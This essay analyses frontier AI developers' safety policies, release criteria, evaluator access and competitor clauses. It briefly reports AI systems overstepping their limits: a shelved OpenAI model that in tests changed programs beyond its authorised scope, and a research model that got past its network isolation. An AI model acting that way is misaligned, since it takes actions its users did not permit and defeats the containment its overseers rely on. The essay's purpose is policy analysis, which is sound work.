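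OpenAI has agreed to part of this. METR can examine checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and it sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Apollo's work on training incentives also covers this stage.

Before a training run starts, an evaluator would benefit from knowing how much computing power the developer plans to use, what abilities it expects the model to have and what result would make it stop. During the run, the evaluator would need test results from checkpoints and reports of serious alarms. Much of this is commercially sensitive. A competitor that knew the size and timing of a run could estimate when the next model would appear. Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of what it cannot publish. Developers could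 share these details with evaluators or a regulator at the time and let the public read the evaluators' conclusions later.

Anthropic's policy already requires some disclosure before release. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and the requirement doesn't cover a model in training that staff have not yet put to practical use.

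### Who decides whether a redaction matters?

Anthropic's policy allows the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust to find that a report is significantly redacted. The wording suggests that any one of them can make this finding alone, so the Trust could act even if the chief executive disagreed. Employees who have read the full report can raise concerns, but no outsider can make the finding.

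The best judge would be someone who has read the hidden passage and doesn't depend on the company for income. That person could ask whether readers might reach a different conclusion if the passage were restored. In the invented case, removing the testers' prompts would probably change nobody's mind, but removing the fact that the safeguards lasted 30 hours could lead readers to assume that they had held.

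METR's evaluation of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, shows how an evaluator can disclose what it has withheld. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed after OpenAI's review: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers had to take METR's word for that, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

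The agreements with METR and Apollo let the evaluator object publicly when it disagrees with the company, but not reveal the disputed passage. Readers then know there is a dispute but cannot judge it. A regulator with access to the full text could judge it for them. The EU's AI Office comes closest to this role because it can compare the full documents with the public summaries.

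## Does publishing criteria reduce the room for safety judgement?

Publishing release criteria can reduce the room for safety judgement, mainly when a developer treats a passing result as sufficient for release. A company can publish a minimum condition and still let its staff refuse a release for reasons the condition doesn't cover. Judgement in favour of release is harder to control, because a developer can choose to release a model that failed the condition, or relax the condition first.

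In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself more freedom to go ahead with a model when safeguards fall short of its own recommendations. In September, OpenAI used its discretion to shelve a model, although no published test score required it to.

### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes legal rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A judge decides the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, when applying it to a particular driver.

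Most safety frameworks contain both rules, such as "The model may answer at most 4 of 100 restricted questions", and standards, such as "Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk". With a standard, someone has to decide at each release what a word like "sufficiently" means.

Kaplow argued that a rule usually takes more effort to write and a standard takes more effort to apply, so rules make most sense for decisions that come up often. Suppose a release rule takes 600 hours to write and 20 hours to apply, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and 120 to apply. After five releases, each has taken 700 hours, and from the sixth release onwards the rule takes less time in total. A rule is therefore better suited to decisions developers repeat at every launch, such as whether staff tested the version customers will get, than to decisions they rarely face, such as what to do with a model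 that has an ability no earlier model had.

Kaplow also warned against comparing a simple rule with a sophisticated standard. xAI's old limit on restricted answers was too simple because it treated weak and powerful models alike. A limit fixed in advance doesn't have to be that simple, and xAI could have written a stricter one for powerful models.

Whether to publish criteria is a separate choice from whether to write them as rules or standards. A developer can publish a standard or keep a rule secret, and several common objections to publishing criteria are objections to using rules, whether or not the rules are published.

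### When staff treat a pass as permission

Suppose a model gives three unsafe answers on a test where the limit is four, but one tester has noticed that its refusals weaken in very long conversations. Because the model passed, the tester has to argue for delaying a product that met the company's own condition, whereas without a limit the people who want to launch would have to argue that the model is safe. A secret limit could have the same effect inside the company, but publication adds pressure from customers and investors, who also know that the model passed.

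The wording of a policy can affect how much room it leaves for safety judgement. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, Anthropic "may deploy" a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds or had the required safeguards, which permitted a release without requiring one. The policy left less discretion over testing, stating that "no further testing is necessary" if a model was not "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. Anthropic measured this by a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment, and could limit further training of a model that was just below a threshold.

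A passing score could plausibly suppress doubts about a model's safety, but there is little evidence that it does. Developers rarely publish their internal arguments about a launch, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

A developer can reduce the risk that published criteria will limit its safety judgement by stating that meeting them is not enough to justify release. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it. By July, it had added that, in cases its commitments don't cover, it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety.

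In November, Anthropic used that freedom to postpone its next frontier model's pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, from that month to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had raised the standards a model must meet before training. He called the delay of about six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

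This is the company's own account, and it concerns training rather than release, but it is an example of a developer choosing to be stricter than its published policy required.

### When the danger is new

The people who write a release rule can include tests only for dangers they have thought of. If staff then test only for those dangers, they may miss others.

Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, had no threshold for cyberattacks. It listed them as an ability that needed more investigation, and allowed testing before or after deployment. The February 2026 rewrite removed even that entry. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover cyberattacks, but its main voluntary policy set no condition on them, and they dominated the following summer's incidents.

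Anthropic did not explain the removal in the new policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have decided that such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether the company dropped the category because its models would have reached any threshold it set. He had no evidence for this, but he could raise the question only because Anthropic had published both versions. A secret policy would have had the same gap, but fewer people would have noticed it.

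A developer can add a standard to its list of rules to catch dangers the list omits. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required staff to make "a compelling case" that they had not overlooked any threat carrying substantial risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly claims that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, as one of the eight main claims in its argument about misalignment.

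Such a clause leaves room for judgement, but staff could satisfy it just by writing a confident paragraph. It works better if someone outside the drafting team has to look for dangers the team missed.

### When penalties discourage precise promises

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and precise promises are the easiest to prove broken. Suppose a company's safeguards normally block 99.5% of restricted requests. The company could promise to block at least 99%, or promise "robust" safeguards. If the rate falls to 98.7% for a week, a prosecutor has a clear case if the company promised 99%, but probably not if it promised "robust" safeguards. The company's lawyers would prefer the vague promise, although the specific one is more useful to readers.

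Mowshowitz asked whether this explains why, in February, Anthropic described many of its aims as public goals rather than commitments. The timing fits, since California's law had taken effect less than two months earlier. But Anthropic had begun replacing specific requirements with general ones in October 2024, almost a year before California's governor signed the law. It gave other reasons at the time, including that tests could not measure what the policy required. By February, it had also moved its legal commitments into a separate document, so it had less need to soften the voluntary one.

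xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after the California law took effect, and gave no reason. That timing also fits, but it doesn't establish a motive.

Comparing each company's binding and voluntary documents gives somewhat better evidence. OpenAI promises less about internal use in its compliance framework than in its voluntary policy, and Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. If fear of penalties leads companies to promise less, their binding documents should contain narrower promises. But those documents might also be narrower simply because the law requires less.

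Legislators can respond by requiring more detail, as New York has, or by having an auditor judge whether the framework is adequate. They could also set higher fines for concealing a failure than for missing a target.

A developer can protect itself by also promising what it will do if it misses a target. In the example, it could promise to restrict access within 24 hours and publish the figures if the blocking rate falls below 99%. A week below 99% would then breach the framework only if the developer failed to take those steps. Readers would still have a numerical threshold, and staff would know what to do when the rate fell below it.

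### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Under the old policy, Anthropic had to act if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready. The February version has no such general duty. The table compares the two texts.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards are not ready** | Use interim measures that give equal assurance; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of comparable models | No general duty to pause |
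| **Later levels of ability** | Names higher safety levels, but leaves the next one largely undefined | Asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| **Scope of commitments** | Applies to Anthropic whatever others do, subject to a competitor clause | Separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry |
| **Board and Trust** | Executives inform them before going ahead | Executives inform them promptly after approving a risk report; both must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
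| **Public account of risk** | Summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem, which no company could solve alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

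The company also argued that it could not yet specify which tests would reveal a dangerous model or what safeguards would then be enough. In Kaplow's terms, it replaced several rules with standards because it did not know enough to write good rules.

Uncertainty about future models is a reason to leave the details open. The promise to stop if the risk is unacceptable was already a standard, so that uncertainty isn't a reason to drop it. Only the argument about competitors supports dropping it.

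### What critics and supporters made of the rewrite

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, reacted rather negatively at first and then became more positive. They thought losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments.

They were less troubled than other critics because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. On their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not follow. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

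Williams and Freund valued the new risk reports, particularly because they cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. They also welcomed the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, but Anthropic sets those goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund wanted more commitments that don't depend on what competitors do, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for models above a certain level of ability. They feared that other companies would cite the rewrite to justify weakening their own promises without publishing anything comparable.

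Mowshowitz was much harsher, arguing that a policy built on flexibility requires readers to trust the company, since Anthropic promises a strong argument and also decides whether it is strong. He also objected that the policy has no condition that automatically blocks a release. The old safety levels were valuable to outsiders because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it had broken its word.

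He also pointed out that Anthropic had removed the preparations that would make a pause practical. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had committed to writing and rehearsing procedures for pausing training. A company that has never practised a pause may find one too disruptive to consider, even if its policy allows it.

Both criticisms are valid, but they concern different uses of discretion. Williams and Freund are right that openly changing a promise is better than leaving in place one the company doesn't intend to honour. Mowshowitz is also right that the change mostly gave Anthropic freedom to proceed, since it had always been free to pause.

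### How the new policy has worked since

Anthropic has met some of its non-binding goals. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The company assessed its own success, but a public goal with a deadline apparently helped to get the work done.

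The threshold for automated AI research is a harder test. Anthropic declared it met in November on the basis of future models. The old policy had a comparable threshold, which also covered projected progress, and reaching it would have required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model's weights.

Anthropic's February policy recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry, but the company does not promise to meet it. Its own plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal AI development, alignment assessments and an externally reviewed risk report. Some of this is demanding, but the finding that once could have stopped training now mainly triggers research and disclosure.

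Anthropic's delay in November suggests that it may still hold back without a rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also proposed legislation on risk assessment, outside testing and the pace of development. Mathur reports that the proposal would let regulators block a release or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable. Such a law would address the collective action problem, because a developer that paused would know that its competitors faced the same test.

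### Did a published rule stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, an agent exceeds its scope if it has permission to repair one program but also changes another.

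Two published texts could have applied. One, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level that can, among other things, contain harmful actions by the model itself. GPT-6 Astra was at that level in cybersecurity, and its successor was probably at least as capable. This requirement is harder to meet when a model oversteps its authority, though strong monitoring and containment might still be enough.

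OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also rules out a release with unacceptable residual risk, but neither document states how often a model may exceed its scope. Both mainly address extreme harm, and most cases of an agent doing more than its user asked would be far less serious.

So no published rule, in Kaplow's sense, required OpenAI to shelve the model. A published standard may have required it, but only after someone judged that the test results made the risk unacceptable. OpenAI's leaders may also have gone beyond the framework and held the model back because customers could not rely on it. An outsider would need the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's reasons to tell these explanations apart.

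OpenAI was also under unusual pressure that month because a research model had just got past its network isolation. Launching a model that didn't reliably stay within its limits would have been hard to defend then, whatever the framework required.

The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can be stricter than its published criteria require, though it gives little reason to expect OpenAI to make the same choice at a less eventful time.

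Kaplow noted that decisions under a standard can gradually turn the standard into a rule, because each decision settles a question for later cases. OpenAI could set such a precedent by publishing the test, how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope, and the rate the company would have accepted. The team behind the next model would then know what it had to achieve. Without such a record, that team could reargue the question from the beginning.

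### Discretion in one direction

A developer could keep the benefits of both rules and judgement by publishing minimum release criteria for every model. Staff could still withhold a model that met the criteria, but anyone who wanted to release one that had failed would have to record and publish their reasons.

A calculation shows why the direction matters. Suppose a developer considers 100 models, of which 20 are unsafe. Its test fails 80% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones. Its reviewers object to 50% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones, and their errors are independent of the test's.

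| How the developer decides | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| The test alone decides | 4 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| The reviewers alone decide | 10 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| A model needs a pass and the reviewers' approval | 2 of 20 | About 65 of 80 |
| Either a pass or the reviewers' approval is enough | 12 of 20 | About 79 of 80 |

The third row shows the one-sided design without exceptions. It releases the fewest unsafe models but holds back about seven more safe ones than the test alone. The fourth row shows the result when staff treat a pass as permission to release and reviewers can freely excuse a failure. If reviewers could excuse failures but also block models that passed, the results would be those in the second row. The design therefore works only if exceptions are rare, and the duty to publish reasons is meant to keep them rare.

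Real reviewers read the test results, so their errors would overlap with the test's and the benefit would be smaller. The benefit would disappear if reviewers always agreed with the test.

The developer also has to decide who may be stricter than the published criteria. If any employee could block a launch indefinitely, one mistaken person could stop a safe model's release. Mowshowitz wants the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and some technical staff to have a veto. A company could give a few named people the power to block a release and let everyone else demand a review within a fixed time.

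Penalties for breaking a published framework complicate the decision to release a model that failed its criteria. A company that publishes its reasons for the release could be giving a prosecutor evidence that it broke its framework. It can reduce this problem by writing an exception procedure into the framework, so that a properly recorded exception complies with it. Regulators would then have to watch for exceptions broad enough to allow any release.

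### Emergencies

In an emergency, staff may need to withdraw a model immediately and explain later. The one-sided design allows this without any special clause.

An emergency that calls for relaxing the criteria is harder to handle. Suppose attackers are exploiting an unknown flaw in hospital software, and an unreleased model can find and repair it, but the model has failed a test of its safeguards against misuse. The developer could give the model to 20 vetted defenders for 14 days, record its reasons the same day, and publish them once hospitals have installed the repair. A general release would not be justified, because only the defenders need the model.

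If the required safeguards were not ready, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed executives to approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. This let the company respond quickly without accepting more risk.

Emergency clauses also tend to become broader over time. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The exception in the second version was much broader, covering any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. An expiry date on each exception would make this broadening harder, because the company would have to justify the exception again.

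### Mistaken thresholds

If a threshold is too lax, staff can be stricter while the company corrects it. A threshold that is too strict causes needless delay until someone publishes an exception or a better threshold.

Thresholds can easily be wrong by a large factor. For its old threshold on AI research, Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year, by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements after the main training. The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, or 35², which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold. The third figure was an informal estimate. The threshold would have been about 550-fold if that figure had been 2, and about 2,200-fold if it had been 4.

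A model can also cross a threshold while the risk remains low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A rule that automatically blocked every such model might have caused a long delay for little benefit. Under the one-sided design, Anthropic could have gone ahead if it published its reasons, and an outside review like METR's would have helped readers judge them.

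If a threshold is wrong for every model, the developer should change it rather than grant the same exception repeatedly. But a developer could also loosen a threshold shortly before a launch to avoid having to justify an exception. To prevent this, a looser threshold could apply only to models whose testing starts after the change. A model already in testing would still need a published exception.

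### Clauses about competitors

Some policies allow a company to weaken its safeguards when a competitor has none. OpenAI's clause is close to the one-sided design because the company must publicly announce any such change.

In its February policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match them, and delay if it has to. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

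Mowshowitz noticed that the three commitments don't cover the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. None of them requires a delay in that case.

In that case, the company would probably rely on a marginal risk argument, which holds that its model adds little to the danger that others already create. This argument can be true for every company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose five developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe in a year. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If any one of them stopped, the total would fall only to about 3.9%, so each could accurately claim that most of the danger would remain without it. If all five reasoned this way, none would stop, and the risk would stay at about 4.9%.

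A published exception should therefore state the risk from the developer's own model as well as that model's share of the total risk. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If it relies on a marginal argument, it must also describe how its competitors' abilities and safeguards compare, the benefits it expects from continuing, and its efforts to encourage regulation. These are good requirements for a lenient exception. But Anthropic doesn't time its risk reports to its launches, so readers might learn its reasons long after a release. By then, a competitor may already have cited that release to justify its own.
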